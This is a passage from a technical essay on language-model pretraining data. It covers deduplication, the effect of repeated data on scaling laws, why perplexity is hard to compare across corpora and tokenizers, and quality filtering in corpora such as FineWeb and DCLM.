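Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four common training sets for copies in two ways. One, exact-substring removal, finds passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one document. It alphabetically sorts the text starting at every position in the corpus, which puts identical passages next to each other, and then deletes the extra copies.

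This misses pages generated from a template, such as flight advertisements that differ only in their cities and dates. Near-duplicate removal catches these by comparing whole documents. It splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences and measures the overlap between two documents as

J = (number of sequences in both) / (number of sequences in either)

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long, so most developers use MinHash. A hash function gives each sequence in a document an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J, the share of their distinct sequences that appear in both, so developers can estimate the overlap by repeating this with many hash functions.

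Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. They treated two documents as copies if all eight numbers matched in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

This is 77 percent for documents that share three quarters of their sequences, but only 5 percent for documents that share half.

Lee and colleagues found copies in all four training sets.

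| Training set | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% |

C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word passage still appeared more than 60,000 times. Later corpora also contain duplicates. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a search for near-duplicates in several finished public corpora. The search marked for removal 45 percent of the documents in the project's own reproduction of the RefinedWeb corpus, which the team had deduplicated in 16 separate parts.

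### What copies cost

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. All three models predicted ordinary C4 text about equally well. Removing exact repeated substrings lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, while repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about 1 point. The clearest benefit was less memorization. After one pass through the training data, the model trained on the original C4 copied 1.9 percent of its generated text word for word from that data, compared with less than 0.2 percent after deduplication.

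If duplicated text did no harm beyond wasting compute, removing it would save little. Even if the model learned nothing from the 7.2 percent of C4 tokens in exact copies, deleting them would give a compute-equivalent gain of only 1.08. The gain for RealNews would be 1.24.

Copies can do more damage than that, however. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90 percent of the tokens were unique and the other 10 percent were a small sample repeated many times. They varied the sample's size, for example repeating 1 percent of the training tokens 10 times, or 0.01 percent 1,000 times.

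The damage was greatest in the middle of this range. Repeating data a few times did little harm, and so did repeating a tiny sample a very large number of times. But when 0.1 percent of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half that size. Training the smaller model on the same number of tokens takes half the compute, so the repeats wasted roughly half the compute used in training. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a sample of this size is small enough to memorize but large enough that memorizing it takes up much of the model's capacity.

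Near-copies of test text in the training set can also distort test results. Lee and colleagues found that Transformer-XL, an older language model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with a near-copy in the training set, 23.6 on the rest, and 21.8 on the whole test set. A model can therefore look more efficient simply because its training text overlaps more with the test.

### When removing copies makes a corpus worse

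Removing every copy that developers can find does not always help much, although these results suggest that it should. Penedo and colleagues expected it to help when they built FineWeb, a public web corpus made from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. They had about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, and 4 trillion after removing near-duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the newest. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens scored little better than one trained on the text with its copies.

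To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They removed the copies within the discarded text, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on the kept text and another on the remaining discarded text. The discarded text produced the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

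The reason is probably that good pages tend to stay online and get copied. A page from 2013 that appears in none of the later snapshots is more likely to be junk. Removing copies across all the snapshots therefore raised the share of junk in the older ones. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on the resulting data matched one trained on RefinedWeb.

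*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the project to more than 1,000 languages, found a similar pattern. In most of the languages its team checked, quality filters removed unusually large shares of the pages that appeared only once and of those with the most copies. The team kept one copy of each page, then repeated it up to ten times if pages with a similar number of copies tended to pass the filters. This generally improved the models, so the number of copies is partly a sign of quality.

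Thorough deduplication still helps in some cases. In *Primus* (2025), removing copies from a small set of cybersecurity pages taken from FineWeb reduced it from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. A model trained on the deduplicated text was clearly better than one trained on a random sample of the same size from the original set. In a narrow collection with this many copies, a random sample contains much less unique text than a deduplicated set of the same size.

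These experiments also show that the number of unique tokens in a corpus depends on how "unique" is defined. FineWeb has 4 trillion under one definition and 20 trillion under another.

### The value of another pass

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) examines how much each additional pass is worth when developers deliberately repeat a whole corpus. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly on subsets of C4. After four passes over 44 billion tokens, their largest model's loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

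This small difference is not negligible, because loss changes slowly with the amount of data. According to the scaling law that Muennighoff and colleagues used, cutting the fresh text by about 17 percent would raise the loss by the same amount. In this experiment, four passes over the same text were therefore worth about as much as one pass over 3.3 times as much fresh text.

To describe the general pattern, they assume that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If a repeat keeps a fraction 1 − δ of the previous value, the effective data from U unique tokens and R repeats is

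D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U

For small δ, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R* = (1 − δ)/δ. R counts repeats after the first pass, so four passes mean R = 3. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at 15.39. For four passes, the formula gives

D′/U = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 3.7

Training for 40 passes over the same text takes 40 times as much compute as one pass but has the effect of only 15.2 times as much fresh text. No number of passes can have the effect of more than 16.4 times as much. The data term in the scaling law is B/D′^β, where D′ is the equivalent amount of fresh text.

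The formula also helps explain the FineWeb result. If the 20 trillion tokens were five full copies of the 4 trillion, one pass over them would be like five passes over the smaller corpus. By the formula, those five passes are worth 18 trillion fresh tokens, so the duplication would have done little harm. Real duplicates are much less evenly spread, and the experiments by Hernandez and colleagues show how harmful it can be to repeat a small part of a corpus many times.

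### How reliable is the figure of 15?

The estimate of R* depends on several choices. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to 182 runs and left out most of those in which extra passes or parameters made the model worse, because their formula does not allow for this. They also applied a similar discount to parameters beyond the number that suits the amount of text. Without this second discount, their estimate of R* drops to 2.9.

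*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) identified another problem with the 2023 study, which had taken the other constants of its scaling law from DeepMind's experiments. Those constants fit the study's own single-pass runs poorly. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the law to the 2023 runs and also trained hundreds of new models, with up to a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes. For each estimate of R*, the next table converts 4, 16 and 40 passes over the same text into the equivalent number of passes of fresh text.

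| Runs and fit | R* | 4 passes | 16 passes | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 runs, original fit | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 2023 runs, original fit without the parameter discount | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2023 runs, refitted without the parameter discount | 23.8 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 20.2 |
| 2023 runs, refitted with the parameter discount | 38.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 25.6 |
| 2026 runs, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
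| 2026 runs, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 14.1 |

Five of the six estimates put the value of four passes between 3.5 and 3.9, so it is fairly certain, unlike the value of 40 passes.

Lovelace and colleagues think the formula itself is wrong for heavy repetition, because it implies that another pass can never do harm. They count repeated tokens in full but add a penalty for overfitting:

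L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U

P is a constant that measures how much harm each repeat does. The penalty grows with model size and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. This version and the effective-data formula each have one constant to fit for repetition, but this version explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among the new multi-pass runs, while the effective-data formula explained 58 percent. The new version also did better on the 2023 runs.

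Because of the penalty, the best number of passes depends on the model's size. With the constants for standard weight decay and 200 million unique tokens, a model with 250 million parameters would stop improving after about eight passes, and one with a billion parameters after about three.

Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more passes over the data, whereas Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested both rules with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The older rule led to a model with 950 million parameters, trained for seven passes, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. The new rule led to a model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes, which reached 17.7.

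A larger corpus may also be worth repeating more times. The theoretical study *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches this conclusion for linear regression, a much simpler problem than language modeling.

### Getting more from the same text

The last two rows of the table differ only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step and so discourages memorization. Raising it to ten times the usual value reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent, but it made models trained on fresh text worse at every compute budget. Stronger weight decay therefore helps only when text is scarce relative to compute.

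Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, fixed the corpus at 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss achievable with unlimited compute. Under the standard recipe of adding passes and parameters, the models eventually overfitted. With much stronger weight decay, about 30 times the usual value for the largest models, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions (ensembling) lowered it further.

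| Recipe | Lowest loss | Data multiplier at that loss | Data multiplier of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The data multiplier is the factor by which the corpus would have to grow for the standard recipe to reach the same loss. The losses of 3.43 and 3.17 are extrapolations to infinitely large models or ensembles, so the last column is more reliable. Kim and colleagues found similar multipliers for corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to hold for larger ones, but frontier models train on trillions of tokens.

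They also report a 17.5-fold data saving in mathematics. They further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent, but it used another team's settings. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, so part of the saving comes from better tuning, which might have improved the 73-billion-token model too.

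Changing the training objective may also help a model learn more from repeated text. Most language models learn to predict the next token, whereas a typical diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, so its task changes with each pass over a document. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two using the effective-data formula and, as the title indicates, favors diffusion when text is limited. Lovelace and colleagues cite another 2025 study that found that a model's tolerance for repetition depends on its training objective.

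Researchers also compete on this problem. In the smallest English track of the BabyLM contest, entrants may use a corpus of at most 10 million words and train their model on at most 100 million words in total, counting repeats, which allows ten passes over a full-size corpus. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two entries produced by Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carried out the research autonomously. On September 8, 2026, the better entry led the public ranking with an average score of 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from any other team.

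### Data progress or method progress?

Strong weight decay, ensembling and a new training objective leave the corpus unchanged, so they count as method progress. Kim and colleagues likewise call their changes "simple algorithmic improvements". In a statistical study, such changes would still appear as growth in effective data, as better text would.

These methods may not count as gains in training efficiency, because efficiency estimates measure the compute needed for a given ability and assume fresh text is available. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model made about 16 passes over the text, as their tuning rule implies, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as a Chinchilla-style model would need for one pass over the same text. Such a recipe is extremely wasteful when fresh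 text is available, but it becomes useful when text runs out.

Deduplicating text and choosing which pages to repeat, as the FineWeb2 team did, are both data progress because they change what the model reads. In Subramanyam and colleagues' quality-aware scaling law, repeated text can lower the quality factor Q in the same way as noise. But their experiments varied only the amount of corrupted text, so they don't show how large the effect of repetition is. Training for more passes on an unchanged corpus is neither data progress nor algorithmic progress, since the improvement comes from extra compute.

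The boundary between data and algorithms is less clear when a training method produces new text, because the method is then also a source of data. Kim and colleagues trained a model on its own output mixed with the original corpus, and it performed better than the model that had written the output. Qiushi Engine's BabyLM entries also used shortened restatements of passages, which are an alternative to repeating them.

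### The effect on efficiency estimates

Ho and colleagues had to choose a definition of D for models trained with very different numbers of passes over their data. Their main analysis uses the size of the training set. Suppose an older model made 40 passes over 100 million tokens. D is then 100 million by dataset size, 4 billion by tokens seen, and about 1.5 billion by the effective-data formula. Training compute estimates based on the first two definitions differ by a factor of 40.

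Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis measuring data as dataset size, tokens seen or discounted tokens, and the median halving times ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months. They describe their core results as broadly the same. The intervals around the medians are too wide to show that the definitions lead to different rates, but the medians themselves imply very different yearly gains, from 2.5-fold at 9.2 months to 11-fold at 3.5 months.

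Discounting repeated tokens is more realistic than ignoring them or counting them in full, but one discount is unlikely to suit every model in the sample. Kim and colleagues point out that the best models on Penn Treebank, one of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues use, relied on strong regularization and ensembling long before large language models appeared. An R* of 15, fitted to GPT-2-style models trained on C4, may undervalue repeated passes over the data in those older models.

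## Comparing perplexity when the training text changes

Ho and colleagues measured progress by perplexity on Wikipedia articles and news text. The test text stayed the same from 2012 to 2023, but researchers changed their training text, how they split text into tokens, and how they ran the tests. Any of these changes can shift a model's perplexity without making the model better or worse at language in general.

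### Loss depends on the text

Some text is easier to predict than other text. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six corpora, using the same tokenizer and recipe throughout. For each corpus, they estimated the lowest loss that models trained on it could reach, both on the corpus itself (E) and on the correct answers in HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation.

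| Training corpus | Main content | Floor on its own text | Floor on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| SlimPajama | Web pages, books, papers and code | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| SmolLM Corpus | Synthetic textbooks and educational pages | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| ProofPile 2 | Mathematics and science | 1.32 | 2.39 |
| StarCoder | Computer code | 0.85 | 2.48 |

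Code has by far the lowest floor on its own text, a perplexity of 2.3 compared with 8.8 for FineWeb, but models trained on it have the highest floor on HellaSwag. FineWeb-Edu's floor on its own text is 0.20 below FineWeb's, although the two have nearly the same floor on HellaSwag. The floors are extrapolations and hard to estimate, but a second form of the scaling law gave values within 0.04 of these for each dataset's own text.

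A model also predicts text better when that text resembles its training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on three corpora, for about 8 billion tokens each. The network was a 421-million-parameter Mamba, a design that differs from both LSTMs and Transformers.

| Training corpus | Loss on C4 | Loss on the Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu |
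|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 4.02 | 2.90 |

Each model has the lower perplexity on the kind of text it was trained on. On the Pile, the model trained on C4 has four times the perplexity of the model trained on the Pile.

The training text may also affect how fast loss falls with compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers, close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data.

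### Tokens, words and bytes

Perplexity also depends on the size of a token. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 100. If the tokenizer splits that word into two pieces, and the model gives each piece a probability of 1 in 10, the prediction is exactly as good. But perplexity is 100 per word and only 10 per token. For a text with W words and T tokens, the conversion is

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(T/W)

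Early language models usually predicted whole words, while later ones predict sub-words, which can be whole words or parts of words. In *Language Models with Transformers*, Wang, Li and Smola (2019) replaced the word vocabulary of a strong LSTM with the sub-word vocabularies of BERT and GPT, two early Transformers. Average perplexity on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 fell by 17.8 points (about 31 percent) with BERT's vocabulary and 10.6 points (about 18 percent) with GPT's. Ho and colleagues cite the larger figure when they put the effect at about 30 percent.

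Wang and colleagues calculated the new perplexities per sub-word, so much of the drop may come from the change of unit. If the tokenizer splits the average word into 1.1 pieces, perplexity would fall from 58 to 40 without any improvement in prediction.

Some researchers converted their results to avoid this problem. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes an adjustment that makes sub-word scores comparable with earlier word-level ones. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) also uses sub-words in training but divides the total loss on WikiText-103 by the number of actual words.

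Counting bytes, the units in which computers store text, works for any tokenizer. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, the paper that introduced that corpus, recommend bits per byte:

bits per byte = (T/B) × L / ln 2

Here L is the loss per token and B is the number of bytes in the text. GPT-2's tokenizer produces about 0.293 tokens per byte on the Pile, so a loss of 2.23 per token is 0.94 bits per byte.

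### How the changes affect the trend

Early models often learned only from the benchmark's own training portion. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists these portions at about 900,000 words for Penn Treebank, 2 million for WikiText-2 and 100 million for WikiText-103. They were small but closely matched the test text. Developers then moved to general web text. GPT-2's training data, for example, left out Wikipedia, which put the model at a disadvantage on WikiText. Later corpora such as the Pile included Wikipedia again.

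The next table combines the sizes that Ho and colleagues collected with the direction in which each change would bias a trend.

| Change over time | Effect on perplexity | Effect on measured progress |
|---|---|---|
| From the benchmark's own training text to web text | Higher, size unknown | Too slow |
| Adding Wikipedia and other selected text to the corpus | 32% lower in one experiment | Too fast |
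| From words to sub-words | 18–31% lower in one experiment | Too fast, around the time of GPT |
| Undoing the special formatting of WikiText-103 | About 10% lower | Too fast, if it became more common |
| Adapting the model during the test | Sometimes about 10% lower | Too fast, if it became more common |
| Moving the test window in larger steps | About 10% higher | Too slow |

The formatting matters because WikiText-103 comes already split into words, with spaces in unusual places, which makes it harder to predict for a model trained on ordinary web pages. The last row concerns Transformers, which process a limited window of text at a time. When researchers move this window in large steps to save compute, the model predicts many tokens with little preceding text.

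Later models could also read longer passages. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly drop in loss from this change was 10 to 60 percent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. They say longer context is probably one way algorithms improved, so its effect is not purely a measurement error.

### Where 8.27 and 5.59 come from

The 32 percent figure comes from experiments by Gao and colleagues. They trained models of the same design, with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 gigabytes of text from each of three sources, after removing passages that overlapped with the tests. In one test, LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage.

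| Training text | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Pile test, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 11.75 | 19.84 | 43.8% | 1.13 |
| CC-100 (filtered Common Crawl) | 8.27 | 11.78 | 49.7% | 1.33 |
| The Pile | 5.59 | 12.78 | 50.1% | 0.94 |

Ho and colleagues describe the fall from 8.27 to 5.59 as the effect of including Wikipedia and other high-quality data. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of Wikipedia. English Wikipedia makes up only 1.5 percent of the Pile by weight, and the rest includes books, scientific papers and code. CC-100 was also closer to Wikipedia than ordinary web text is, because its creators used a model trained on Wikipedia to decide which pages to keep.

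The effect is large by the standards of the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10 percent. At that rate, the fall from 8.27 to 5.59 takes

ln(8.27/5.59) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 3.7 years

If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, as they estimate, 3.7 years of progress would count as a 40-fold reduction in compute. Gao and colleagues got the same fall in perplexity by changing only the training text.

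On LAMBADA, the same change of corpus raised perplexity by 8 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged. The gain on WikiText therefore reflects how well the Pile matches Wikipedia more than it reflects general ability. These results show that better training text can improve perplexity a great deal when it is closer to the test text, although Steven Byrnes expected only a slight improvement.

Even two tests made from Wikipedia can rank training sets differently. CC-100 gave a much better result than unfiltered Common Crawl on WikiText but a worse one on the Wikipedia section of the Pile's test set (1.18 bits per byte, compared with 1.03). The reason is unclear, but the two tests contain different selections of articles and may format them differently.

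### Does the overall trend survive?

Ho and colleagues doubt that changes in testing explain the fall in perplexity, mainly because 10 percent every year seems too large. They also excluded non-standard evaluations. To check the effect of tokenization, they added a term for vocabulary size to their model. With this term, the median halving time was 8.0 months, close to the original 8.4, and the model predicted held-out results equally well.

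The size of the trend is good evidence that some progress was real. A decline of 10 percent a year for eleven years lowers perplexity by 69 percent, more than any single change in the table. The size is weaker evidence that the estimated rate is right, because a one-time change can still affect the slope of a trend line. If perplexity fell by 31 percent halfway through an eleven-year period and was otherwise constant, a straight-line fit to evenly spaced models would show a decline of about 5 percent a year, half the estimated rate. The actual bias from sub-words should be smaller, since some models kept predicting whole words and some researchers converted their scores.

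The vocabulary check is less reassuring than it looks because a single term for vocabulary size cannot capture the effect of moving from words to sub-words on both benchmarks. The move shrinks the WikiText-103 vocabulary from about 268,000 entries to perhaps 30,000 or 50,000, but enlarges the Penn Treebank vocabulary, which starts at only 10,000 words. Perplexity per token falls in both cases.

Ho and colleagues expect differences in training text to cause only minor bias, because most models in their sample were trained on large general corpora, but they do not test this statistically. Other details of the sample make their claim about the corpora doubtful. It includes 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. The most common vocabulary sizes also match those of the benchmarks' word lists, which suggests that many of the models were trained on the benchmarks'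 own training text.

If the earliest models had the training text that best matched the test, progress over the whole period may look too slow. Comparisons that start with GPT-2 are more likely to make progress look too fast, because GPT-2 had no Wikipedia in its training data. In the first preprint, the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, compared with 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. This is weak evidence, because it involves few models and the halving time for Gopher was also short, at 6.9 months.

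The changes in text and testing probably did not create the trend, but they could have changed its speed substantially. They also make the "data efficiency" that Ho and colleagues estimate harder to interpret, because it combines the effects of better methods, generally better text, and how closely each model's training text resembles Wikipedia or old news articles.

### Partial remedies

Bits per byte corrects for differences in token size, but not for a training corpus that resembles the test text. Using one tokenizer for every model has the same limitation and requires new training runs. It also leaves out any real benefit from better tokenizers, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 1.68-fold from earlier studies but consider too uncertain to include in their total.

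Testing on many kinds of text reduces the influence of any one of them. Gao and colleagues tested their three models on 22 domains, and the model trained on the Pile did best in all of them. The comparison favored the Pile, which contains training text from all 22. The size of the gain also varied widely. Training on the Pile instead of CC-100 lowered the result from 1.65 to 0.56 bits per byte on computer code, but only from 1.09 to 1.00 on filtered web pages. An average over domains therefore depends on how much weight each one gets. Unfiltered Common Crawl beat CC-100 in 21 of the 22 domains, although it did worse on WikiText and LAMBADA.

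Researchers can also test on text written after all the models finished training, so no model could have trained on copies of it. Lee and colleagues showed with Transformer-XL that near-copies of test text in the training data can lower perplexity by more than half. But newer text favors models with more recent training data, which includes more of the names and events in the test text. Newer text may also resemble one training corpus more than another, as older text does.

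### Converting one loss into another

A different approach is to measure how losses on different texts relate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues paired models with the same number of parameters and training tokens but different corpora, and found that their losses follow

L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the two models' losses, each on its own corpus, and E₀ and E₁ are the floors. K and κ are constants that depend on the pair of corpora. From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, K is 0.63 and κ is 1.10. A loss of 2.97 on FineWeb-Edu is 1.00 above the floor, so the matching loss on StarCoder is 0.63 above its floor of 0.85, or 1.48. The corresponding perplexities are 19.5 and 4.4, although both models used the same method and compute.

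The relation held for models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest runs used to fit it. With only eight runs on a new corpus, it explained about 99 percent of the variation in loss across all 88 runs, while scaling laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45 and 98 percent.

However, converting a loss does not show which corpus is better. The formula gives the losses that two equally large training runs would reach on two different texts, and a lower loss may only mean that the text is easier to predict. To compare the corpora, a researcher has to test both models on the same data.

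Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at different points in training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Checkpoints trained on the same corpus fell along one curve, and changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially. The curve barely moved when they switched between Mamba and the Transformer Llama, changed the model size or context length, or tried different optimizer settings.

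This supports using loss to compare methods on a fixed corpus, as Gundlach and colleagues did. If two networks learn from the same text and reach the same loss, they should do about equally well on these tasks. There may be exceptions. Some models from another team did not follow the expected curve, possibly because they used the same parameters to read and to predict tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relation.

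The paper subtitled *Data Determines Loss-to-Loss Scaling Laws* examines how loss translates into task performance, not how much compute it takes to lower the loss. A better architecture could reach a given point on the curve relating the two with a tenth of the compute and leave the curve unchanged. The experiments therefore do not show that data accounts for most of the progress in efficiency, although the subtitle could easily suggest this.

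### Why researchers turn to task scores

When models are trained on different corpora, even an average loss over several texts can favor the wrong model. Among the three Mamba models, the one trained on the Pile had the lowest average loss on five general corpora, at 3.41, compared with 3.63 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. But on the answers to five benchmarks, the FineWeb-Edu model had a lower average loss than the Pile model, at 3.88 compared with 4.70.

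About half of that lead came from MMLU. The model trained on C4 did best on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The best corpus therefore still depends on which tasks researchers choose, but the tasks at least measure abilities that researchers want the model to have.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found another reason to prefer tasks. Models with the same loss on a benchmark's correct answers had about the same error rate, whichever corpus they were trained on, which was not true of models with the same training loss. Loss on the correct answers is therefore a fairly good common measure across corpora. It also changes more smoothly than accuracy, which can stay at chance until a model becomes quite good.

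For these reasons, Gundlach and colleagues, who call perplexity "a dataset-relative benchmark", used only one corpus. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and his co-author used held-out loss only to find the best model size for each combination of recipe and corpus. They then compared the results by accuracy on OLMES, a set of ten benchmarks.

Comparing models by accuracy was noisier, and they trained at least three copies of each model for their scaling curves. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer NeoX recipe scored lower than GPT-2's on OLMES despite reaching a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu, though they think this may be noise. Models trained on the Pile also did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, an older corpus of pages linked from Reddit. They suggest that the Pile's patents, legal opinions and code do little to help small models answer questions in ordinary English. The Pile's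 strong result on WikiText would not have revealed this weakness, although benchmarks can also favor particular training text.

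## What filtering and curation are worth in compute

Researchers can compare two corpora directly by training the same network on each, with the same recipe and compute, and seeing which model answers more task questions correctly. Most of these experiments compare subsets of Common Crawl, which differ mainly in how their makers cleaned the pages.

### From web pages to training text

*DataComp-LM*, or DCLM, is a project for testing selections of training data. Its raw pool contains all Common Crawl data from before 2023, about 200 billion documents or 240 trillion tokens.

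To turn web pages into a corpus, developers have to extract the text from each page's code and leave out menus and other clutter. Common Crawl supplies ready-extracted text, which C4 and several other older corpora use. DCLM compared this text with the output of two stricter programs, resiliparse and trafilatura, and applied the same filters to each version afterwards. On Core, DCLM's average over 22 tasks, random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. A 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 20.7 when trained on Common Crawl's version, 24.1 on resiliparse's and 24.5 on trafilatura's.

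Simple rules then remove pages that are in other languages, are repetitive or contain hardly any ordinary words. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several filters to a random sample of the DCLM pool and counted the remaining tokens.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English text only | 28.2% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
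| All the RefinedWeb rules together | 13% |
| RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and a quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

The classifier is a small program that learns to tell good pages from ordinary ones. The DCLM team trained theirs with fastText, a fast tool that looks only at words and word pairs, on about 400,000 documents. Half were random pages that had passed the rules, and half were examples of good text from a set of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The team then kept the top-scoring 10 percent of pages, which left 3.8 trillion tokens after deduplication.

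This simple classifier, fastText, beat more elaborate methods. At 1.4 billion parameters, the Core score was 27.5 with the rules alone, 28.6 when a language model judged whether each page was helpful, and 30.2 with fastText. The choice of which text to use as good examples mattered more than the type of classifier. At 6.9 billion parameters, the score was 41.0 when the examples were forum posts and instructions, and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia.

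FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token corpus, selects pages based on a language model's judgments of quality. UltraFineWeb uses a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers to sort pages into quality levels, and it also includes text from a model that rewrote the worst pages once and the best in five styles. This rewritten text makes up 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens, so a gain from using Nemotron-CC does not come purely from filtering.

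### What a classifier selects

It seems natural that such a filter works by finding pages similar to the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier gives page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and in the web pool. A page scores highly if it is much more common among the good examples than on the web, even if it is rare in both. The filter therefore removes typical web pages more reliably than it finds typical good ones.

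Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. But for most sets of good examples, the model's loss on those examples fell at first and then rose, sometimes above the loss of a model trained on unfiltered text. Measuring progress by perplexity could therefore hide much of the benefit of filtering, or even make filtering look harmful.

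### Turning a score into a compute multiplier

DCLM fixes the model, recipe and compute at five scales, so that entrants can change only the text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Pool to select from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 469 billion tokens |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.64 trillion |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.18 trillion |
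| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 7.85 trillion |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 15.7 trillion |

Models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four older corpora, had similar Core scores: 34.2 for C4, 35.0 for Dolma, 35.3 for RedPajama and 36.9 for RefinedWeb. The DCLM team also trained models of this size on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline for two lengths of time.

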